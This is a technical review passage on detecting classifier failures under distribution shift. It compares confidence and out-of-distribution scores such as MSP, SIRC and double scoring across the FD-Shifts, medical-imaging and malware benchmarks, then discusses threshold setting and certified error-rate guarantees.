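An OOD detector is counted as correct when it accepts an in-distribution image, even one the classifier gets wrong. It can therefore improve its result by giving these misclassified images higher scores, although a failure predictor should give them lower ones.

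For example, suppose a test set has eight images: four correct answers (C), two ordinary errors (E) and two new-class images (N). The first score ranks them C C C N C N E E from highest to lowest, and the second ranks them E E C C C N C N. The table gives each score's AUROC under three ways of counting the ordinary errors.

| What the test separates | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| New-class images from all ordinary images | 0.58 | 0.92 |
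| Correct answers from both errors and new-class images | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Correct answers from new-class images, with ordinary errors removed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The second score looks far better as an OOD detector only because it ranks the ordinary errors at the top. Both scores place the new-class images in the same positions relative to the correct answers.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend removing ordinary errors when testing on new classes. Leaving them in as acceptable inputs rewards the second score for giving wrong answers high confidence, while counting them as failures mixes detection of new classes with detection of ordinary errors. Removal is a sensible way to study new classes on their own, but it makes the two scores look equal, so it is only safe alongside a separate test on ordinary errors. The middle row is the better guide for choosing a system to deploy, because the operator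 has to deal with both kinds of failure.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same effect in real networks. Energy beat MSP at separating ordinary images from iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, mainly because it ranked misclassified ordinary images closer to correctly classified ones. It was no better than MSP at separating the wildlife photographs from correctly classified images.

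The best measure of disagreement within an ensemble may also depend on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the most reliable of its measures for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but that the best measure for selective prediction was the one matched to the loss the operator cares about.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed a combined score, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), to detect new classes while keeping MSP's ability to detect ordinary errors. It takes a main score $S_1$, such as MSP or negative entropy, and a second score $S_2$ computed from the features:

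$$\text{SIRC} = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Here $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of the main score, which is 1 for MSP. The second score, $S_2$, can be the overall size of the features or the negative length of their residual, the part outside the main directions of variation. The constants come from the training images, with $a$ set to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation.

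For an image with an average $S_2$, the second bracket is 1.05, so an MSP of 0.90 gives a score of −0.105 and an MSP of 0.50 gives −0.525. If $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4, and an MSP of 0.90 gives −0.84. This unfamiliar image therefore ranks below the ordinary image with an MSP of 0.50. The second bracket hardly varies among ordinary images, so their ranking stays close to that of MSP. However, $S_2$ can't lower the confidence of an image whose MSP has rounded to exactly 1, because the first bracket is then zero.

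Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows the share of failures accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct answers. The new-class figure is an average over nine datasets. ViM is an OOD score that adds the residual to energy.

| Score | Ordinary errors accepted | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Negative entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
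| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| Residual alone | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC improved the detection of new classes while barely worsening the detection of ordinary errors. Adding the residual to entropy lowered the average acceptance rate for new-class inputs by 8.2 points. That average is somewhat misleading, because nearly two thirds of the gain came from a single dataset of random noise, where the rate fell from 51.6% to 4.9%. There was no gain on iNaturalist or on new classes chosen to resemble the 200 known ones.

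SIRC is also robust to a bad second score. On colonoscopy images, the residual ranked new-class images worse than chance, yet SIRC accepted only 0.6 percentage points more of them than entropy alone did.

The best score also depended on the mix of failures and how heavily each kind was penalised. MSP did best when ordinary errors accounted for most of the loss, and the other scores caught up as new-class images became more common or were penalised more heavily. An operator can set the penalties but seldom knows how many new-class inputs will arrive, which favours a cautious combination like SIRC over a specialised OOD score.

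### Two thresholds, DS-F1 and DS-AURC

Li, Sha and colleagues, whose method uses separate scores for familiarity and confidence, accept a prediction only if both pass their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

In the earlier two-feature example, a clinic could require an MSP of at least 0.90 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of at most 10. It would accept the typical lesion, refer the borderline one because its MSP is 0.83, and refer the remote one because its distance is 32. Unlike a combined score, the separate thresholds show why each image was referred, so the clinic can respond differently to the two cases.

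To evaluate such pairs, Li, Sha and colleagues mix ordinary and new-class images and count every accepted new-class image as an error. DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the best balance of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds achieves:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{correct and accepted}}{\text{all accepted}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct and accepted}}{\text{all ordinary images}}$$

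The denominator of recall includes ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so even a detector with perfect scores can't reach an F1 of 1. At accuracy $a$, the maximum F1 is $2a/(1+a)$, or 0.87 for a classifier that is right 77.3% of the time.

DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Coverage $u$ is the share of ordinary images accepted, and many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. The metric takes the lowest selective risk among those pairs and averages it over all coverages:

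$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{(\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}})\text{ with coverage }u} \text{risk}(\tau_{\text{OOD}}, \tau_{\text{ID}})\; du$$

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that double scoring never does worse than single scoring on these metrics. This must be true, because setting one threshold low enough switches that score off. But even a useless second score can seem to help, because the search picks whichever thresholds happen to suit the test images. In their own results, pairing MSP with itself lowered the area on CIFAR-100 slightly, from 0.2026 to 0.2024, although the second copy adds no information.

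It is fairer to choose the thresholds on data other than the test data. Li, Sha and colleagues did this once, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. For the new classes, they used CIFAR-10 to choose the thresholds and handwritten digits to test them. They used ReAct as the familiarity score, which caps unusually large feature values before computing a score from the logits.

| Rule | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds on the test set |
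|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Two thresholds still perform better than one, but only by 1.1 points. Choosing them on the test set overstated the result by 5.9 points, several times the gain from adding a second score. The best MSP threshold was also very different on the two datasets, at 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data.

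### Results on OpenOOD

The OpenOOD benchmark sorts images from new classes into those similar to the known classes and those very different from them. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the similar images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the very different ones include digits, textures and scenes. The table gives DS-AURC (lower is better) with MSP as the confidence score.

| Familiarity score | CIFAR-100: similar / very different | ImageNet: similar / very different |
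|---|---|---|
| None (MSP only) | 0.202 / 0.368 | 0.241 / 0.098 |
| Energy | 0.198 / 0.342 | 0.241 / 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.202 / 0.355 | 0.226 / 0.077 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.197 / 0.335 | 0.229 / 0.079 |
| ViM | 0.198 / 0.321 | 0.232 / 0.082 |

Adding nearest-neighbour distance lowered DS-AURC by 9% and 19% for very different images, but by 2.5% and 5% for similar ones. DS-F1 changed even less. For similar images, the best of the familiarity scores tested raised it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.15 on ImageNet. Both metrics use the best thresholds on the test set, so the real benefit for similar images could be close to zero.

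Another comparison in the paper can't be right as reported. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that MSP is a good confidence score and ViM a poor one, because swapping their roles raised DS-AURC on similar images from 0.198 to 0.673. But the rule accepts an image when both scores pass, so swapping the roles can't change which images it can accept. The swapped version also has a lower DS-F1 than MSP alone, which contradicts their own proof. The likely cause is an error in the threshold search. The results in the table are consistent with the proof but would be worth recomputing.

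### SURE+

Li, Sha and colleagues also changed the classifier's training. They found that SURE, which combines mixup, flat minima and the correctness ranking loss, predicted ordinary errors well, but on CIFAR-100 it was worse than standard training at detecting images very different from the training data. Their method, SURE+, drops the correctness ranking loss and the angle-based last layer. It keeps a running average of the weights, recomputes the network's normalisation statistics after training, and uses a gentler variant of sharpness-aware minimization. It also adds a loss on training images that are blended with textures but keep their original labels.

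The CIFAR-100 results below are averages over three runs. AURC is computed on ordinary images only, OOD AUROC uses MSP, and DS-AURC uses MSP combined with nearest-neighbour distance.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC | OOD AUROC: similar / very different | DS-AURC: similar / very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3% | 0.062 | 80.8% / 79.3% | 0.197 / 0.335 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 0.045 | 79.2% / 74.2% | 0.183 / 0.340 |
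| SURE+ | 81.7% | 0.039 | 82.1% / 83.0% | 0.173 / 0.253 |

SURE+ was best in every column, partly because it makes fewer errors. It improved AURC by 0.022 over standard training, but about 0.010 of that would have occurred even if both methods had ranked their predictions perfectly.

The paper says that every component of SURE+ contributes, but its step-by-step results mainly support the texture blending. With MSP alone, DS-AURC for very different images rose from 0.352 after the two removals from SURE to 0.368 after the changes to weight averaging, normalisation and optimisation, then fell to 0.314 when the texture-blending loss was added. One of the datasets of very different images consists of textures, so some of that improvement may not carry over to other unfamiliar inputs.

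On ImageNet, with a large pretrained transformer, SURE+ raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5% and lowered AURC from 0.028 to 0.023. For similar new classes, PixMix, an older method that also blends training images with other pictures, did better than SURE+. It reached a DS-AURC of 0.140 with Mahalanobis distance, while the lowest for SURE+ was 0.145, with ReAct.

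## What the benchmarks found across distribution shifts

A change in the data can cause more silent failures in three ways. The classifier may make more errors, the score may rank those errors less well, or all the scores may rise, so that a fixed threshold accepts more predictions. The table below gives a made-up example in which a clinic processes 100 images a week with a threshold of 0.80. Each row after the first changes one thing.

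| | Wrong answers | Accepted | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual images | 10 | 83 | 2 |
| More errors, equally good ranking | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Worse ranking | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| Every score 0.05 higher | 10 | 93 | 5 |

Extra errors lower accuracy, worse ranking lowers failure AUROC, and a rise or fall in the scores changes coverage at the old threshold. AURC and AUGRC combine accuracy and ranking, but they depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same if all the scores rise without changing order. Most benchmarks report metrics of this kind, which give little information about whether an old threshold will still work.

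### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare scores from all four research traditions on the same shifts. It uses six image datasets:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 15 kinds of corruption and, for CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses
- BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes, with unseen subclasses
- iWildCam, photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, with cameras in new places
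- CAMELYON, microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour, with a new hospital
- SVHN, the photographed house numbers

Every dataset except BREEDS and CAMELYON also has tests with new classes. The scores include MSP, entropy, maximum logit, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, Mahalanobis distance, and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a network to output its own confidence.

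No method beat the softmax baselines (ordinary MSP and MSP averaged over 50 dropout passes) across the whole range. The table gives some of the AURC values, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better). The ConfidNet rows are for a convolutional network, and the others are for a vision transformer.

| Test | Score | Its AURC | MSP's AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, no shift | ConfidNet | 143 | 62.3 |
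| iWildCam, new cameras | ConfidNet | 144 | 69.5 |
| CAMELYON, no shift | ConfidNet | 5.04 | 10.1 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | ConfidNet | 132 | 143 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | Mahalanobis distance | 158 | 70.0 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | Mahalanobis distance | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | MSP averaged over dropout | 304 | 62.5 |

ConfidNet did better than the headline suggests, with a lower AURC than MSP on both CAMELYON tests and all five CIFAR-10 tests. On CIFAR-100 its failure AUROC was better (88.9% against 87.4%), but its AURC was slightly worse (72.7 against 70.2) because the classifier paired with it was less accurate. The serious failure was on iWildCam, where ConfidNet's failure AUROC was 70.8% and MSP's was 89.1%. Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet for only eight epochs there, compared with 220 on CIFAR-100, though four were enough on CAMELYON.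 An operator could have caught this failure before deployment, because it also occurred on unshifted images.

The results for Mahalanobis distance show that an OOD score can work well on one distribution shift and poorly on another. On SVHN, its AURC was about 2 above the minimum, while MSP's was about 6 above. This advantage looks smaller in the raw AURCs because new-class images make up so much of the test that even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 47. On unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance had a failure AUROC of only 57.6%, compared with 81.8% for MSP.

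The dropout result is the most worrying because tests on familiar data favored the model that did worse at a new hospital. On CAMELYON images without a shift, both transformers were 99.6% accurate, and the one with dropout had the better AURC, at 0.05 against 0.09. At the new hospital, the dropout model's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the other's fell to 83.4%. The two had different training settings, including the learning rate, so dropout itself may not have caused the larger drop.

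FD-Shifts also found that mutual information, which should be high for unfamiliar inputs, was no better at detecting new classes than measures of ambiguity. With the convolutional networks, mutual information had a worse AURC on new animal species (218) than the average entropy of the dropout passes did (175). Jaeger and colleagues conclude that such measures don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

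The main weakness of FD-Shifts is its choice of networks. Its convolutional networks are small or old (VGG-13 for CIFAR, ResNet-50 for the three harder datasets), and it includes no ensembles. Later work has qualified the result more than overturned it. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores ranked highest, and CANARY beat MSP on newer ImageNet classifiers, but by less than one point of failure AUROC on average. Repairing the logits brought larger gains on classifiers whose MSP ranks badly.

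### Separating errors from ranking

FD-Shifts also reports accuracy and failure AUROC, so the AUGRC formula can show how much of the increase in silent failures under shift comes from the change in each. The table gives silent failures per 1,000 images, averaged over all coverages, for the vision transformer with MSP. The middle column combines the accuracy under shift with the failure AUROC from before the shift. The figures are approximate because they use averages over several training runs.

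| Shift | Before | After, if only accuracy had changed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 11 | 44 | 49 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 1.4 | 39 | 69 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 0.1 | 16 | 43 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 64 | 60 | 55 |

Under corruption, most of the damage came from extra errors. MSP ranked errors almost as well as before, with failure AUROC falling from 94.9% to 92.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the new hospital, worse ranking did more harm than the extra errors, and failure AUROC fell from 98.1% to 78.6%. On iWildCam, both accuracy and ranking improved slightly, so a new location doesn't always make a classifier less reliable.

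The contrast is weaker for the convolutional networks, whose failure AUROC fell by 18 points at the new hospital and by 7 points under corruption on CIFAR-10. Testing only on corrupted images would therefore have overstated how well MSP performs at a new hospital. But the two results come from different datasets, so they can't show that a change of hospital is harder than corruption in general.

### How much the classifier matters

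In FD-Shifts, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer lowered MSP's AURC at the new hospital from 143 to 62.5, far more than switching to any other confidence score did. The transformer had a lower AURC on every dataset except iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's higher accuracy, since the two types of network ranked their answers about equally well.

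*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* shows that ranking can also vary a lot between classifiers. It compares 523 ImageNet classifiers on ordinary test images, mainly using MSP. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on its most confident 47% of images and 95% accurate on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. A smaller transformer had lower overall accuracy and a worse AURC than EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so it is the only one of the two that an operator who needs 95% accuracy could use.

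Part of the difference comes from the confidence score, however, because Cattelan and Silva fixed much of EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking by repairing its logits. Using the same score to compare every classifier can make a good classifier look unreliable if the score doesn't suit it.

The study also compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture but differed in one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network, called the teacher, improved failure AUROC and calibration more than adversarial training, semi-supervised training or pretraining on a larger dataset did. It helped even when the teacher was much worse on both measures. One set of experiments removed parts of a larger network to make smaller ones, then trained them by distillation from the original. The smaller networks ranked their answers better than the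 original did.

These pairs are better evidence about training than a ranking of 523 models, since other differences between models can hide or imitate the effect of training. The effect of size, by contrast, depended on the architecture. In one family, larger models ranked their answers better but were worse calibrated, and the reverse was true in another. None of these results involves a covariate shift. A companion study reports that distillation also helps detect new classes, but that doesn't show whether it helps under a covariate shift, such as a move to a new hospital.

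### Three methods outside their original tests

A method also has to work on classifiers other than the ones its inventors used. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) is a replication study of three error detectors from software engineering:

- SelfChecker compares an image's features at several layers with those of the training images, and raises an alarm if most layers suggest a different class.
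- DeepInfer works backwards from the network's output to find conditions that the input should satisfy.
- Prophecy learns decision trees that predict errors from the activity of individual neurons.

The study used 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank and medical records, and one CIFAR-10 network. It reproduced SelfChecker's published result on SelfChecker's own CIFAR-10 network, where the method caught 64% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct predictions. SelfChecker crashed on tabular data until the researchers changed its code.

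DeepInfer needed similar changes before it could run on images, and its published results were only partly reproducible. It flagged none of the 153 predictions from one diabetes model, 54 of which were wrong. For a bank model, it marked 1,500 of 2,116 answers as wrong, although 1,713 were right. The study still rates DeepInfer as generally the most effective of the three after the changes, but the other two also performed poorly.

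Some of the models were also poorly suited to testing error detectors. After the researchers prepared a new test set for the credit data, all nine credit models got exactly 67 of 100 cases right. They probably gave every applicant the same answer. If so, an error detector would in effect be predicting who is creditworthy.

The experiments included no distribution shift and no comparison with MSP, which the study dismisses as unreliable, citing earlier papers. The experiments are good evidence that published code can be hard to reuse, but they can't show whether any of these methods beats MSP, the simplest alternative.

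### Corruptions, sites and subtypes in medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores on six medical datasets. They focused on images like the training data, because a deployed system usually receives mostly such images. The datasets include tiny microscope images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and 42,670 test photographs of retinas. The scores include MSP, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, Trust Score and ConfidNet.

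None of the nine scores consistently outperformed MSP on failure AUROC or the false positive rate at 80% recall. Unlike FD-Shifts, this comparison includes ensembles and Trust Score. However, the breast ultrasound test set had only about 156 images, too few to distinguish nine scores reliably. Only the colon tissue dataset involved a change of site, with training and test images from different clinical centres.

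Bungert and colleagues added the missing shifts on four tasks. The table gives the AURC of MSP in percent, averaged over three training runs and over all shifts of each type.

| Task | No shift | Corruptions | New site or batch | Unseen subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
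| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |

Results on corrupted images did not reliably predict the effect of a real change of site. Corruptions did less harm than a new site on chest X-rays, but more harm than new batches of images on cell microscopy. The average for corruptions also depends on how severe the researchers chose to make them, so a developer can't use it to predict what will happen at a particular hospital.

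The clearest warning comes from skin lesions, where MSP's AURC stayed below 1% on corrupted images and images from new hospitals but reached 49.3% on unseen subtypes. This means that, averaged over all coverages, nearly half of the accepted answers on those subtypes were wrong. The best of the other scores had an AURC of 45.5%, so none of the tested scores would have made this classifier reliable. A clinic that tested only blurred images and images from other hospitals would have missed the problem.

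Bungert and colleagues looked at the most confident errors and found that the unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, much like the malignant lesions in the training set. Distance scores also miss errors of this kind, where an image has features typical of the wrong class.

The better score could also depend on the type of shift. ConfidNet beat MSP on corrupted images of lung nodules (7.5 against 8.2) but did worse on unseen kinds of nodule (15.7 against 12.1). On chest X-rays, DeVries and Taylor's method did slightly better than MSP under corruption and slightly worse at new sites, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

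A method's performance could differ even between two shifts of the same type. On skin lesions, DeVries and Taylor's method performed best when the new images came from a cancer centre in New York, but did poorly when they came from the Barcelona hospital. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout made results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. An average over shifts can therefore hide how a method performs on the shift a particular clinic faces.

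Bungert and colleagues name MSP averaged over dropout passes as the best method overall. That result comes from only three tasks, because on skin lesions the figures with and without dropout are identical in all four columns. Random dropout passes would almost certainly have changed at least one digit, so dropout was probably inactive in that test. On the other three tasks, dropout improved AURC modestly, by at most 1.1 percentage points, and it made results slightly worse on corrupted microscope images.

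### Malware over 30 months

The medical benchmarks test a single shift from one dataset to another, but data can also change gradually. Herzog and colleagues followed ten malware detectors for Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The detectors started with apps from 2021 and received 400 newly labelled apps a month for retraining. Some detectors had more than one confidence score, giving 16 combinations of detector and score.

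This study measures all three effects of shift separately. Every detector got worse at finding malware, with F1 falling by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. Failure AUROC also declined for 13 of the 16 combinations. The scores moved too, so although Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month to refer about 400 apps, or 11.7% of arrivals on average, the average share actually referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%.

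The table shows two detectors, each with two scores, and a third detector that had the lowest E-AURC. Both scores for a detector apply to the same predictions, so any difference in their results comes from the scores alone. HCC's neighbour score measures how poorly an app fits with its nearest training examples.

| Detector and score | E-AURC (×100) | Failure AUROC: first / last six months | Apps referred |
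|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, MSP | 4.53 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 9.9% |
| HCC, MSP | 5.36 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC, neighbour score | 7.12 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 16.2% |
| CADE, MSP | 7.04 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance to class centre | 8.20 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 12.7% |

MSP ranked errors better than the alternative in both pairs. CADE's distance score relies on errors lying far from the centre of each class, but many lay close to it. Among the 1% of apps that this score rated most reliable, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. New malware that resembles harmless apps would produce this pattern.

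Even the best scores caught only a minority of errors. The 400 apps with the lowest confidence scores in a month accounted for at most 30.6% of that month's errors on average, while a random selection would have accounted for 11.7%.

Rejecting uncertain predictions also lowered F1 among the accepted apps for 9 of the 16 combinations. For HCC, F1 fell from 39.1% to 25.8% with MSP but rose to 43.2% with the neighbour score, even though MSP ranked errors better. This happens because withholding a correct malware warning lowers F1, while accepting a correct "harmless" label does not raise it. The drop matters if withheld warnings are lost, but if an analyst reviews every withheld app, F1 on the accepted apps is a misleading measure of the whole system.

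The steady decline didn't appear on three older collections of apps, where F1 was roughly stable or improved. But a rising F1 doesn't show that the confidence score still works. On one of these collections, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. Retraining may have contributed, because it used labels for the apps about which the detector was least certain. It may therefore have corrected the errors that were easy to spot and left the confident ones.

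### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Both the ranking and the thresholds deteriorated in the malware study, but in a study of chest X-rays the ranking deteriorated much less than the thresholds. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether an X-ray showed one of 12 conditions, and there were 303,768 decisions per network.

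The main test was to identify which positive findings were false alarms. One method used a confidence score, the distance between the network's output and the threshold for calling a condition present. The other used a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, on the theory that the network is more likely to be wrong when areas outside the chest influence its answer. These are the results for the convolutional network.

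| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Positive findings that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Failure AUROC, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Failure AUROC, saliency map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly, but it worked about as well at the new hospitals, Stanford and Hanoi, as at the original one, NIH. On CAMELYON, by contrast, confidence was much worse at ranking predictions at a new hospital. Differences in labeling may partly explain the contrast. Several radiologists agreed on the labels at Stanford and Hanoi, but NIH's labels came from automatic analysis of written reports, so some NIH predictions counted as errors were probably correct. These noisy labels could have lowered the score measured at NIH and hidden a real decline at the new hospitals.

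The detection thresholds performed much worse. At NIH, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs (edema). At Stanford, it detected fewer than 1% because its outputs for edema had dropped below the old threshold, although it still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well (ordinary classification AUROC of 0.83). For some other conditions, the detection rate rose, so a single correction for the whole hospital would not have solved the problem.

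Chapagai and colleagues found that saliency maps added nothing useful to a failure detector that combined confidence with agreement between the predictions for each X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the combination on NIH data. For the convolutional network, adding the saliency score changed failure AUROC by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so the rule learned at NIH adjusted for saliency in the wrong direction there.

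For the convolutional network, there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the maps. Let $M_c(u,v)$ be the map for condition $c$ before the removal of negative values, $H$ and $W$ its height and width, $z_c$ the logit and $b_c$ a constant. Then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The only information the map adds to the logit is where in the image the evidence lies. That does little to identify errors, because a confident false alarm usually rests on something inside the chest, just as a correct finding does. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the positive findings reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

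## Setting the threshold and knowing when it stops working

The clinic must choose a threshold to turn a ranking into decisions. It can do this by weighing the harm from errors against the burden of referrals, by considering how many images its doctors can read, or by setting a maximum error rate. New data can make any of these thresholds wrong, even if the ranking stays good.

### Costs, capacity or a maximum error rate

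With known costs, Chow's rule gives the threshold directly: accept a prediction if its expected cost is no higher than the cost of a referral. When errors differ in cost, each predicted class needs its own threshold. With $C_{\text{ref}}$ the cost of a referral, $C_{\text{miss}}$ that of a missed cancer and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ that of a false alarm, the clinic should accept

$$\text{"benign" if } P(\text{malignant} \mid x) \leq \frac{C_{\text{ref}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}, \qquad \text{"malignant" if } P(\text{benign} \mid x) \leq \frac{C_{\text{ref}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

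If the three costs are 1, 100 and 5, it should accept "benign" at a probability of 0.99 or more and "malignant" at 0.80 or more.

This calculation needs accurate probabilities. If the score doesn't provide them, the clinic can add up the total cost of errors and referrals at each threshold on labelled images and choose the threshold with the lowest total. For the eight lesions in the first section, suppose an error costs 2.5 times as much as a referral. Accepting A to E then gives the lowest total cost, equal to 5.5 referrals. If an error costs five times as much as a referral, the clinic should accept only A and B.

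The harder problem is specifying the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine assigning a cost to disengaging an autopilot. *MOBA* (2019) describes a model that avoids part of the problem by limiting the share of rejected cases, so the user needs to know only the costs of the two kinds of error.

A limit on the abstention rate suits a clinic whose bottleneck is the doctor's time, a situation that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* addresses. If 200 images arrive each day and the doctor can read 40, the threshold should be the 20th percentile of recent confidence scores. Setting it this way requires no labels, but it doesn't limit the error rate. If twice as many images become doubtful, the doctor still reads 40 and the clinic accepts the classifier's predictions for the rest.

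The third option is to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping their error rate below a target. But the clinic knows only the error rate on a labelled sample, not the true rate. If 2% of accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 100 of them will contain no errors 13% of the time. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn in *When should we trust the annotation?* that a threshold that just meets the target on held-out data can therefore miss it on new data.

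### A guarantee from held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this sampling error:

1. Set aside $m$ labelled images that played no part in training the classifier or its confidence score.
2. At a given threshold, count the accepted images $n$ and the errors among them $k$.
3. Find the largest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. This is the bound $b$ that solves

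$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

4. Accept the threshold if $b$ is below the target, and search for the threshold with the highest coverage that passes.

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. For one threshold fixed in advance, the true rate exceeds the bound with probability at most $\delta$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. To certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the clinic needs

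$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

or 299 accepted images without an error. If there is one error, it needs 473 images, and with two errors 628.

Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The procedure therefore divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds its binary search tries, which is about $\log_2 m$. With 5,000 held-out images, the search tries 13 thresholds, so each gets $0.05/13 = 0.0038$, and the number of error-free images required rises from 299 to 554. The proof treats these thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one after seeing the previous result. This does little harm if the true error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls. Fixing a list of thresholds beforehand avoids the issue.

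Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a confidence level of 99.9%, choosing thresholds on about 5,000 images and checking them on another 5,000. The system met all six target error rates in the check. For the 1% target, it accepted 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

However, the reported bounds look too low for 99.9% confidence. At the 1% target, the first half had about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images. Solving the equation for those numbers gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. The procedure is unaffected, but the coverage it certifies at 99.9% confidence would be lower than the published figures.

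The confidence level describes how reliably the procedure works across random draws of held-out images. If many clinics used the procedure at 95%, each with its own held-out images, up to one in twenty could get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a weaker guarantee, which limits the chance that the next accepted prediction is wrong, averaged over possible held-out sets. Both guarantees apply to accepted predictions as a whole, not to any particular image, and assume that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

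### ShiftGuard's certified coverage

*ShiftGuard* (November 2026) measured how much coverage such a guarantee allows when labels are scarce. It tested five scores on one ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10: MSP, entropy, distance to the predicted class's average features, a learned combination of MSP and entropy, and a learned combination of all three. It fixed 21 thresholds per score in advance and corrected for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. The table gives the share of test images that could be accepted using each score with a certified error rate of at most 5%.

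| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
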